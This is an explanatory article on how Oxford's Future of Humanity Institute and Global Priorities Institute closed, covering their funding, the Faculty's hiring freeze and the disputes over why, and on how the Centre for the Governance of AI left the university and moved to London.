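# Where Oxford's existential-risk researchers went after the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute closed

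## The two Oxford institutes and what they did

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were research institutes at the University of Oxford. FHI ran from 2005 to 16 April 2024, and GPI from 2018 to the end of July 2025. Both were part of the Faculty of Philosophy, and from 2021 they worked in the same building. They mainly studied the far future of humanity: what could destroy it, how much it matters morally, and what people alive now should do about it. Since the closures, some of their researchers have left the university, the city, or both.

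### The ideas

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. The definition excludes even terrible disasters if humanity eventually recovers from them.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The Global Priorities Institute began with a stronger version, defining longtermism in a 2018 update as the view that the moral value of our actions depends primarily on their effects in the very long run.

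Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded FHI, had already connected the two ideas in a 2003 paper on "astronomical waste". *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of FHI's first researchers (Sandberg, 2024), treats that paper as a foundation of much that followed. Bostrom argued that a civilisation that spread through the universe could contain an enormous amount of value, so any delay in spreading would lose some of it. But extinction would forfeit all of it, while even a long delay would lose only a tiny fraction. Someone who wants to maximise total value should therefore put safety well ahead of speed.

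Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and acts on what it finds. It took shape in Oxford largely through the philosophers Toby Ord, who worked at FHI, and William MacAskill, who co-founded GPI.

FHI's own field was macrostrategy, the study of how present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. GPI's was global priorities research, which is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on which problems should get resources first. In the *Global Priorities Institute Annual Report 2020*, Greaves (2020) framed it as the question of what an agent should do with a given amount of resources if her aim is to do the most good.

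### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom started FHI with enough money for three years. It came from a gift of more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, made to Oxford in 2005. The journalist Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that the gift was the largest in the university's history at the time and that FHI got a small portion of it.

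For its first few years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director. Their output included 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg, who admits some bias in his history, says a fair amount of this work may have been done more to meet the terms of grants than to answer the questions they cared about. One early project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement.

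Artificial intelligence gradually became FHI's main focus. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people and the difficulty of controlling them. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, while he was still writing it.

The book also changed the institute's finances. Up to 2016, FHI had received modest sums, including £2.5 million from the interdisciplinary Oxford Martin School, £0.9 million from the reinsurer Amlin for work on systemic risk in insurance, and about £760,000 from private donors. After *Superintelligence*, its researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and €2 million from the European Research Council. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker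 with close ties to effective altruism, then became the main funder. Its *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records a general support grant of $1,995,425, listed as £1.6 million in Sandberg's accounts. A second award, in 2018, was worth up to £13.3 million.

That second award was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. Its maximum was about three times what the Martin School, Amlin and the private donors had given in total in FHI's first decade, but much of it depended on hiring. Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) describes £6 million up front, with further funds earmarked for recruiting staff. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* gives a slightly higher maximum of £13.4 million over three years. It lists $12.25 million (something over £9 million) as committed and the remainder as conditional on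 successful hiring. To draw the full sum, FHI had to add staff, which it could not do without the Faculty. Sandberg writes that a large part of the money stayed unspent, and he blames the Faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the freeze it imposed from 2020.

At its peak, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. It hired on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg says that dismissing someone at the university is practically impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual people and part with those who did not fit. He guesses that about 30% of people on these contracts got an extension. This turnover may well have kept standards high, but it also made the institute fragile. FHI had to recruit steadily just to stay the same size, and if hiring stopped, it would shrink as contracts expired.

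Two schemes for younger people began in 2018. The Research Scholars Programme, led by the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, brought early-career researchers to FHI for two years. FHI's senior staff had found that applicants for ordinary posts tended to stick to narrow topics, and they hoped to train people who would work more broadly. The other scheme gave scholarships for the DPhil, Oxford's version of the PhD, to students whose work was close to FHI's, in subjects as different as law and zoology. The 2018 award funded up to eight students. Open Philanthropy later added $939,263 for more doctoral places and a further £1.3 million to hire research scholars.

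By this time FHI's research had several branches:

- **AI safety**, the technical problem of building AI systems that people can control. FHI's work ranged from the thesis that a highly intelligent system need not have good aims to designs for systems that an operator can safely interrupt.
- **AI governance**, the study and design of the rules, institutions and policies under which people develop and use AI. A technical solution would be little use if nobody adopted it, and Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on that problem. It became FHI's largest team, and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).
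- **Biosecurity**, which covered natural and engineered pandemics. The team worked on tracing a new pathogen to its laboratory of origin and attended UN meetings on biological weapons. During the Covid pandemic FHI researchers helped to estimate how well different government measures had worked.
- **Macrostrategy**, which at FHI meant looking for "crucial considerations", Bostrom's name for facts or arguments that would overturn a plan instead of merely adjusting it.
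- **Digital minds**, a late addition under Robert Long, on whether AI systems could be conscious or have interests that count morally.

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) drew on much of this to present existential risk to general readers.

According to Sandberg, FHI's researchers deliberately took up neglected questions, showed that they could make progress on them, attracted others, and let each question go once it could survive elsewhere. People also moved from FHI to other institutions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator, became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which started at Cambridge in 2012. So some of the dispersal after FHI closed continued a pattern that was already more than ten years old.

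### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI developed alongside FHI. *Michelle Hutchinson hopes to shape the world by shaping the ideas* (Wiblin, Hutchinson and Harris, 2017) discussed the plan a few weeks before it took effect. Hutchinson, who was helping to set GPI up, wanted it to be at least the beginnings of an academic wing for effective altruism. GPI was working closely with FHI at the time, and the hope was for it to operate independently from January 2018.

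Sources disagree about when the institute was founded, probably because of that overlap. The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* gives 2018, when GPI formally became an Oxford institute. MacAskill's *Nonprofits* gives 2017, when he and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, its first director, were already working under its name.

Open Philanthropy was an early backer of the Global Priorities Institute too. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute* lists a grant of £2.4 million over five years, partly for early-career research posts without tenure. The University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens* lists two other donors. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured the posts of Greaves, MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, and the investor Shamil Chandaria committed £1 million. By late 2021 the institute had 15 full-time researchers.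 It began with philosophy and economics and later added psychology.

GPI aimed to found an academic field through ordinary academic work. Its researchers wrote for peer-reviewed journals such as *Ethics*, *Noûs* and the *Journal of Development Economics*. They ran 20 workshops, two series of memorial lectures, a summer programme for early-career researchers and a predoctoral programme in economics whose alumni went on to universities including Stanford, Chicago and MIT.

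The case for reducing existential risk usually rests on expected value, which is the chance of success multiplied by the value of the outcome. By this measure, even a tiny chance of saving the whole future outweighs a near-certain smaller good. Philosophers call the willingness to accept whatever such calculations recommend "fanaticism", and many take it as a reason to distrust the method. Whether that objection succeeds was one of GPI's first topics, and fairly typical of its work. Its researchers did not reach a shared position, so donors who believed in longtermism were in effect also funding some of its better critics. *Ethics* published Hayden Wilkinson's "In Defence of Fanaticism" in 2022 and David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" in 2024.

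The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had a looser style than the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which Ough calls "less zany" and "more academically legible". In its closing statement, FHI said it had tried to shield its researchers from ordinary academic pressures. They had no duty to teach and, as funding improved, less and less need to publish in the usual places. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

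Hutchinson wanted GPI to be legible because she feared that effective altruism could fail to grow, as cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had. She thought those fields had stalled partly because their enthusiasts dismissed academics in neighbouring fields and won press attention before much of the science existed, after which chemists and cryobiologists tended to shut them out. (Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of molecular nanotechnology, had been working at FHI since 2011.) The contrast between the institutes has limits, since FHI's staff also published in peer-reviewed journals throughout, and people from the two institutes wrote papers together. GPI's more conventional approach did not prevent it from closing only 15 months after FHI.

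### Inside the Faculty of Philosophy

Hutchinson told Wiblin and colleagues that an institute of this kind at Oxford has "to be based in a faculty". The Faculty of Philosophy employed the staff of both institutes, and their grants went through its accounts. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on panels that appointed its researchers. New recruits' salaries had to fit the university's pay structure, however much donors gave.

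Bostrom or Greaves could therefore persuade a funder to give money and still depend on the Faculty's administrators to spend it. FHI's staff jokingly defined a unit of work called the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into FHI's account within the Faculty, after both the funder and the university had approved it. The story is FHI's own, and the Faculty might tell it differently, but it shows that the Faculty still controlled the money after the university had approved it.

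Being in a philosophy faculty also limited whom the institutes could hire. GPI needed economists, but Hutchinson found that they wanted to be in the economics department. In late 2018, GPI still described its economics side as the harder one to build, and Vivalt, the economist who succeeded Greaves as director, made it a priority again. Sandberg recalls that at FHI, senior appointments from other disciplines were nearly impossible to arrange. This was a serious handicap because the institute's main subjects by then were AI and pandemics.

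As a partial workaround, Open Philanthropy gave $400,000 towards FHI's administrative and operating costs through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity outside the university. The grant could pay for support but could not create university posts. The institutes accepted the constraints of being part of the university because they wanted the Oxford name, doctoral students, and attention from other academics that an independent charity would have struggled to get.

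### Trajan House

Both institutes started in Littlegate House, an office block in the centre of Oxford, where FHI put desks everywhere they would fit. According to *Trajan House*, a notice from the University of Oxford's estates office, the institutes moved because they needed room to expand and wanted to collaborate more closely. The university leased about half of Trajan House, a former school building on Mill Street. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that builds the effective altruism movement, leased the other half.

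Open Philanthropy gave the university and CEA a total of $776,271 towards the new office, which they were to share with the Forethought Foundation, a charity led by MacAskill that promoted global priorities research at other universities. FHI was in the building by May 2021. CEA's *EA Hub Office Manager*, an early job advertisement, lists seven organisations there, with GovAI separate from FHI, and describes a community of over 80 people.

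The building's layout encouraged people from different organisations to eat and talk together, and a researcher could leave the university's payroll and keep working there. Those still on the payroll had to follow university rules, so FHI's staff were not allowed to use the building's nap room.

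## How Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI took more than three years to close. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring or raising money. Staff left and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute shut on 16 April 2024. The Faculty's reasons are disputed, and the university has said very little about them.

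### The freeze

In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes how FHI's staff listed the risks to their own institute in a shared document in 2019 and voted on the suggestions. Many people named administrative difficulties with the university, including a hiring freeze. Another popular suggestion was that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents and had little effect. The FHI veteran who told Ough about the list thought that it, too, had probably stayed private and had little effect.

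The freeze in late 2020 still came as a shock. FHI could not hire staff, take on new research scholars or seek new funds. The Faculty sometimes relaxed the hiring ban after negotiation, but never lifted it. Every former staff member who spoke to Ough believed the freeze was meant to throttle their work. Bostrom remembers rules and procedures multiplying around then, and wishes he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

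FHI relied on short contracts, so a hiring ban could shrink it much faster than an institute with permanent staff. As a rough illustration, suppose that 40 people have contracts averaging two and a half years, with start dates spread evenly. Sixteen contracts would end each year. If about five people stayed on, in line with the 30% that Sandberg guesses were offered extensions, 11 would leave, and the institute would have to recruit 11 people a year to remain at 40. Without recruits, it would fall to about 29 people after one year and 18 after two. After two and a half years, when everyone's first contract had ended, 12 would be left.

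The real decline was less regular. Sandberg, Ord and Drexler had been at FHI for many years and stayed to the end, while the largest team, which worked on AI governance, left together in 2021. The 30% figure also reflects normal times, when FHI was choosing whom to keep. During the freeze it presumably wanted to keep more of them, but the Faculty made the final decision on renewals. A researcher with a year left at an institute that cannot hire also has a good reason to look for another job. According to Ough, FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level by June 2022.

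FHI found it hardest to keep its younger researchers. The Research Scholars Programme lasted two years and took no one new after 2020, so its last scholars would have finished by about the end of 2022. Sandberg says the freeze cost FHI several lead researchers and "especially the promising and diverse cohort of junior researchers". Short contracts had spared FHI from having to dismiss people, and they also let the Faculty shrink the institute without dismissals.

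The freeze also helps to explain why FHI left a large part of its 2018 Open Philanthropy grant unspent, since so much of the grant depended on recruitment. The grant was meant to cover three years, and roughly two had passed when the freeze began. FHI grew to its largest size in those two years but apparently still hired more slowly than its funding allowed. The hiring ban probably did more harm than the fundraising ban, because FHI already had more money than it could spend on posts.

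### The last two years

FHI's administrative capacity declined along with its research staff. Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs there, sometimes worked 22-hour days. When she left in June 2022, the Faculty seconded a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year. At Trajan House, boxes from the move stood unopened for months and senior researchers came in less often. "It felt like FHI was dying a slow death," the AI researcher Lewis Hammond, who had joined in 2019, told Ough.

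In the summer of 2022, there was brief hope of new funding. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist, was planning to give large sums to longtermist projects, and people from Trajan House, including FHI staff, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas that year to see him. His business collapsed that autumn in a huge fraud, which hurt the reputation of effective altruism and the people around it. Even if his business had survived, it is unclear how FHI could have taken his money while the Faculty barred it from fundraising.

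In January 2023, Bostrom published an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had learned that a critic was about to publish it. In the email, he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur to illustrate how most listeners would take the claim. He repudiated the email in an accompanying apology, but some FHI staff disapproved of the apology as well.

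The university suspended him while it and the Faculty investigated. He went back to work after a university representative told him in August 2023, "We do not consider you to be a racist", and accepted that his apology was sincere.

Whatever its outcome, the suspension harmed FHI by leaving it with nobody who could negotiate for it during the investigation. Bostrom could not contact his colleagues or do anything connected with FHI. When his staff asked about the institute's future, the university refused to discuss it with them because that was the director's business.

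The decision not to renew the contracts came within months of his return. Sandberg writes that the Faculty announced it in late 2023, but word of the closure itself seems to have spread poorly. Hammond learned of it in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk in Trajan House and told him that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer. Sandberg's final report appeared in Oxford's online archive on 12 April, four days before the institute closed. The remaining staff and some friends held what they called a wake in a pub, and Ord then posted the closing statement on the website. University staff barred the other organisations in Trajan House from using the empty room. Bostrom was in the Alps working on a book. He told Ough that the end was a relief, because he had expected the Faculty to let FHI "bleed out".

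### The dispute over the causes

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty. Sandberg calls it a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account. Another former staff member told Ough that FHI had once lost a new recruit because the Faculty was slow. Sandberg also complains that the rules made it impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, and that this sometimes prevented FHI from appointing candidates from under-represented groups.

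A more serious case arose during the pandemic. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of Covid during the first wave. It gave tailored analysis to officials in several governments and reached 10,000 users a day. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which might have given warning of a second wave, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. But some of the money was for software engineers from outside the university, and the expansion never happened because accepting the money was too difficult administratively. "This was quite frustrating," Kulveit told Ough, and he began to worry that the same mismatch in speed would affect FHI's work on other risks.

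The story is weak evidence of the Faculty's motives. It is persuasive because the harm is easy to see, as the work was urgent and somebody had offered to fund it. But Kulveit was planning for the second wave, so the problem probably arose before the freeze of late 2020, and a university that took months to process any grant would have failed him even if it had nothing against FHI.

The evidence of actual hostility is thin and consists of impressions, mostly from people on one side of the quarrel. Several members of staff told Ough relations grew worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard" for FHI, and a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected personal grudges. Bostrom gives a less personal explanation. He thinks the Faculty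 was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and then appointing a replacement 40 years later, whereas FHI wanted to change its staff as its questions changed.

FHI's size must have made this harder. It had outgrown the Faculty that housed it, and far more of its people worked outside philosophy than in it. A department set up to employ philosophers therefore had to handle contracts, travel and grants, often in a hurry, for a larger group of people doing other work.

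FHI was also difficult to administer. The university criticised its staff for using Gmail instead of Outlook and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, which left the Faculty paying the monthly bill. Each lapse was trivial, but together they seem to have given FHI a bad reputation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who went on to run the Cambridge centre, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Ough quotes him in his account of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left well before the freeze, so the friction he describes also predates Timpson. The change of chair can therefore explain why relations got worse, but not why they were already poor.

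At one point FHI tried to bypass the Faculty by asking Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to suggest to the vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not take this well. Its reaction is understandable, since a donor's opinion about who should run part of a university sounds a lot like pressure.

Some critics faulted Bostrom himself. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021 with a letter to Bostrom that he shared with FHI's staff and some of its allies. He praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, put little effort into communicating with staff, and placed his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. The letter later reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought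 it was well meant but said it "set us back administratively by about a year". Cotton-Barratt told Ough in 2024 that he had hoped to help FHI improve, and that the world had lost somewhere special.

Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, is harsher. She told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode the signs that something was wrong. She thinks his stubbornness suits a philosopher but not the head of an institute that has to survive in a political setting. Cremer is critical of FHI in general and considers much of its research low quality, so she was less likely than Cotton-Barratt to give Bostrom the benefit of the doubt. But they agree on the main point, that he neglected the politics.

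Sandberg largely concedes it too. Under the heading "Where we failed", he says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable, long-term relationship with the Faculty. He says it also made serious mistakes several times with other parts of the university, because its staff misjudged how people would take their messages. He recommends that anyone in the same position find friendly locals who can act as translators. He also thinks FHI kept a small group's informal structure for too long as it grew, and somewhat failed to replace it with a better one.

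These admissions deserve some weight, because Sandberg and Cotton-Barratt liked FHI and had good reason to blame the Faculty. The admissions explain how FHI lost the Faculty's goodwill, but not why the Faculty chose a remedy as drastic as a freeze or kept it in place for more than three years.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) shared a Faculty, a building and a large donor with FHI, yet it lasted 15 months longer. The Faculty's rules were therefore not enough on their own to end an institute as quickly as FHI ended. But GPI was also much smaller, and its researchers wrote for journals that philosophers respect, so the comparison cannot show whether FHI suffered for its conduct, its size or its subject matter. In his speech at the wake, Ord called the end of FHI "overdetermined", meaning that there was more than enough to cause it. That seems about right for the slow decline, although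 someone still had to make the final decision to close the institute.

### What the university has said

Oxford has said little publicly about why it closed FHI. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the statement it had already issued, which said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. The statement acknowledged the institute's important contribution and said the university expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue working on the subject. A spokesperson gave the student newspaper Cherwell a similar statement for its article *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, calling the decision "difficult" and thanking the research team, but again giving no reason.

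Bostrom told Ough that Oxford said it was closing FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. He also said that when he asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

Lack of capacity plausibly explains what happened early on. Sandberg himself says that the Faculty had too few administrators to handle FHI's hiring, and the institute must have been a heavy load at its peak. The explanation is less convincing for late 2023, when FHI had shrunk a great deal and would have been easier to manage than it had been in years. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, promising "big-picture thinking" about a future with AI. Ough assumes that Oxford meant it as a replacement. A new lab with new staff might well need less administration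 than FHI did, so the announcement does not prove the stated reason false, but it does suggest that the Faculty had room for research on the future of AI and did not want FHI to do it.

Bostrom's email cannot have started the decline, because he published it more than two years after the freeze began. The email and the Bankman-Fried affair could still have made FHI harder to defend inside Oxford. Cherwell reported both controversies alongside the closure and took its headline from Émile Torres, the philosopher and critic of longtermism who had found the email. But nobody has produced evidence that either controversy influenced the decision to close FHI, and the investigation had ended in Bostrom's favour.

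The Faculty has never publicly explained what led to the freeze, whether it meant the freeze to be temporary, or what FHI could have done to end it. It is even slightly unclear who ordered the freeze, since FHI and Sandberg name the Faculty, while Ough writes that the university froze the institute's hiring. Oxford also hasn't said why it let the last contracts lapse when FHI still had unspent donations, or what happened to that money. Most of what is known about the closure therefore comes from people who lost their institute in it. They have been fairly frank about their own mistakes, but they can only guess at Oxford's reasoning.

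### The failed rescues

FHI's senior staff spent much of this period looking for a solution. One idea was to appoint a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom remained in charge of research. This would have addressed the complaints in Cotton-Barratt's letter and might have given the Faculty someone easier to work with. But FHI would have remained in the Faculty, and the freeze would have continued unless the chief executive could negotiate an end to it.

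FHI also looked for ways to leave the Faculty of Philosophy while staying at Oxford. It considered joining one of the university's colleges and discussed a transfer with the Faculty of Physics. Although a philosopher had founded FHI, many of its researchers were not philosophers, and some studied the physical limits of what advanced civilisations could achieve. The transfer never took place, and Ough reports that FHI's staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it.

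They also discussed a full spin-out, in which FHI would leave Oxford and continue as a separate legal body. Only this option would have fully freed it from the university's hiring rules and pay scales, but staff were reluctant because they valued their association with Oxford.

That reluctance was partly practical. FHI worked on subjects that many academics found ridiculous, and Sandberg recalls that a number of them once drew "sneers of derision". A reader who might ignore a private think tank on human extinction or mind uploading would pay attention to one from Oxford. Bostrom made the same point in a 2018 poem, which Sandberg reprints. He complains about the thousand meetings, emails and rules, then asks why FHI should not be based in Oxford anyway, since its odd habits are safe from ridicule where people still wear academic gowns.

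Oxford's protection mattered more to FHI in 2005 than in 2020. By 2020, *Superintelligence* had been a bestseller, Bostrom had addressed the United Nations, members of FHI had presented their work to Parliament, and AI companies had their own safety researchers. FHI was well enough known to attract donors and recruits under its own name. Staying at Oxford had once meant writing a great many emails, but it now meant a ban on hiring. Bostrom seems to have come to agree, since he regretted not closing the institute sooner. "I'm now a free man," he told Ough in 2024, adding that he had had his fill of academia. FHI's AI governance team had decided to leave Oxford three years earlier, and left while it still had a full staff to take with it.

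## How the Centre for the Governance of AI left the university in 2021

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) left the University of Oxford almost three years before FHI closed, but stayed in the city until April 2025, when it moved to London. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

### The team at FHI

GovAI traces its history to a research group on the global politics of AI that formed at Yale in 2016. The Governance of AI Program began at FHI in 2017. In 2018 Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded GovAI as the successor to both. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs it, was a founding member of the Yale group.

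Dafoe published a research agenda for the field in 2018. Sandberg also highlights a report on malicious uses of AI, Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI capabilities, and a proposal for a "windfall clause", which would spread the profits of advanced AI beyond the companies that make it. Little of this was philosophy. GovAI sorted its 2021 publications under headings such as political science, law and policy, the economics of AI, and history. The team belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy only because FHI did, so it probably had less to lose by leaving than FHI's philosophers.

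### Two accounts of the departure

According to Sandberg, the team left to escape the Faculty administration's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI gave a different reason when it announced the change in 2021. DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Dafoe a senior job. The university told GovAI that he could not hold posts at both places, and that GovAI would lose its status as an Oxford research centre if he gave up his Oxford post. The team chose to become an independent nonprofit.

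Other details in the announcement make the two accounts easier to reconcile. The team had already considered setting up a nonprofit, partly because it expected "much lower administrative overhead". Most of the people it counted as members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks, so being based at Oxford mattered less to them than to the rest of FHI.

GovAI did not mention the freeze, which was less than a year old. It had good reason to be tactful, since it hoped to involve five people from FHI, including Garfinkel and Toby Ord, and needed the university's approval. Sandberg was writing three years later, when FHI was closing and had little left to lose. Both accounts are probably true but incomplete. Dafoe's job offer explains why the team left in 2021, and the Faculty's restrictions help explain why it didn't try harder to stay. The freeze would also have made it difficult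 to recruit a new director from outside, although neither GovAI nor Sandberg mentions this.

A reader of the announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of AI companies with a DeepMind employee as co-leader, since regulation could affect Alphabet's share price. GovAI replied that it would continue to work on regulation. It planned a board on which no single group from industry, policy or academia would hold a majority, and it expected people with a clear conflict of interest to withdraw from related decisions. It was not accepting money from private companies.

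By the relaunch that October, GovAI was describing Dafoe as its president, who now advised the organisation and worked on some of its research, while Garfinkel led it as acting director. It is unclear whether the criticism contributed to this change. Dafoe remained on the advisory board until 2024, so for about three years a senior DeepMind employee helped advise a body that studied how governments should regulate companies like his. Leaving the university had freed GovAI from Oxford's rule on dual appointments, but it then had to manage the conflict of interest itself.

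### How the separation worked

GovAI left the university before it had a legal body of its own. The EA Forum's reference page *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates its independence to June 2021, and GovAI announced its relaunch as a nonprofit on 28 October. Between those dates, staff members Markus Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux did most of the practical work. They completed the departure from Oxford, reorganised the management, built a website and raised money.

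They also arranged for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to act as GovAI's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that typically receives donations, employs staff and handles accounts for a project with no legal status of its own. The arrangement let GovAI start work without first registering a charity and building a finance department. CEA was also a convenient choice because both organisations worked in Trajan House.

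The relaunch announcement names ten people in the leadership and core team, but they were not all employees. Dafoe worked for DeepMind, and Garfinkel was still a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team. GovAI expected most of its collaborators to remain employed by other organisations. Ord joined the advisory board but kept his job at FHI. The team left together in the sense that its leaders and research programme continued outside the university, but it did not simply move from one employer to another.

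GovAI called CEA's sponsorship temporary, but it did not have separate legal entities until 2024, the year FHI closed. By then its sponsor was Effective Ventures, the charity through which Open Philanthropy had once paid some of FHI's administrative costs.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes how, in this second spin-out, the organisation set up an American charity with tax-exempt status and a British nonprofit company limited by guarantee, which has no shareholders. The American entity controls the British one, although GovAI developed within an Oxford faculty and now has its main office in London.

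The advisory board became a formal board of directors, and Dafoe and Ajeya Cotra left it. The new members were Ding, by then a political scientist at George Washington University, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator who had helped start the Cambridge centre on existential risk. They joined Ord, Helen Toner of the American think tank Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

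Once independent, GovAI had to hire people to take over the many operations that Effective Ventures had handled for it. Its operations team more than doubled in 2024, and it spent nearly $800,000 that year, about 13% of its total spending, on outside contractors, including lawyers. Unlike FHI's administrators, GovAI's now answered to its own director. Garfinkel could hire more of them when the work grew, whereas FHI had to ask the Faculty.

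### Money and freedom to hire

GovAI raised $3.8 million in 2021 for its work over the following years. In its review of the year, it thanked Open Philanthropy, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and an anonymous donor. GovAI would say only that this donor was a nonprofit whose money came from outside the AI industry.

While the freeze kept FHI from raising money or hiring freely, GovAI could use Open Philanthropy's money to advertise jobs, and by its relaunch it was looking for a chief of staff and research fellows. Garfinkel wrote that leaving Oxford had given GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and designing new programmes. GovAI also no longer had to fit salaries into the university's pay structure.

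The centre used this freedom partly to hire people a philosophy faculty would have struggled to find posts for. Its chief of staff, Georg Arndt, had been an economic consultant and a project manager at FHI. It later recruited hiring specialists, a research editor and a general counsel. It also ran programmes with little connection to academic careers, such as a part-time course for people working on American policy, which it first tried in 2023.

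GovAI was free of the Faculty, but it still relied heavily on one donor. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum page, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund a little over $600,000, and Effective Altruism Funds a little over $170,000. Open Philanthropy's share was about four-fifths of the total from these three. GovAI said in its *Annual Report 2023*, which also covers early 2024, that it wanted a wider range of supporters and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. A year later, it was still planning to hire one. If Open Philanthropy had lost interest, GovAI could have shrunk as FHI did, though for a different reason.

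### From Oxford to London

GovAI was still in Trajan House with FHI, GPI and CEA when it relaunched. It continued to bring new researchers to Oxford for three-month fellowships in 2023 and 2024.

By early 2024, GovAI expected to outgrow its office and was about to look for another. It chose central London, citing a larger pool of potential recruits, closer contact with policymakers, and stronger links with other civil society organisations. None of its reasons was a complaint about the University of Oxford, which it had left more than three years earlier. GovAI expected the move to cause some disruption for its staff.

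GovAI moved to a new office in King's Cross in April 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It chose a larger office to make room for visiting experts and bigger groups of fellows. It also began to hold more events. One, in November 2025, brought together the minister for AI, researchers from DeepMind and Stanford, and a representative of the AI company Anthropic to discuss AI governance since the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It is easier for a minister to attend an evening event in King's Cross than in Oxford.

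| Date | People | Money | Main office |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 10 in the leadership and core team, some with other employers | $3.8 million raised in 2021 | Oxford |
| End of 2024 | 30 full-time staff | $6.07 million spent in 2024 | Oxford |
| End of 2025 | 40 full-time staff | $11.9 million spent in 2025 | London |

The 2021 figures are not directly comparable with the later ones. GovAI raised the $3.8 million to spend over several years, and not all ten people were on its payroll. The full-time totals for 2024 and 2025 include researchers on visiting posts, which usually last a year. GovAI still clearly grew a great deal, and much of the growth came before it left Oxford. It had about 20 staff at the start of 2024 and 30 by the end of that year.

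Part of the rise in spending in 2025 came from the cost of being in London. Facilities and equipment accounted for about 10% of the budget in 2024, or roughly $600,000. In 2025 they accounted for about 20%, or $2.4 million, including the one-off cost of fitting out the new office. This $1.8 million increase was nearly a third of the year's total increase in spending.

GovAI's main base is London, but it has also expanded in Washington, DC. In early 2024 it hoped to hire one or two policy researchers there. It ran its first fellowship in the city in October 2025, and planned to open an office there in 2026 for its fellows and long-term researchers.

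### Where the early staff went

Dafoe was the first of the founders to leave for an AI company. By October 2021 he headed DeepMind's team on long-term AI strategy and governance. Le Roux, who had helped organise the centre's separation from Oxford, joined Anthropic in early 2023 as chief of staff to its president.

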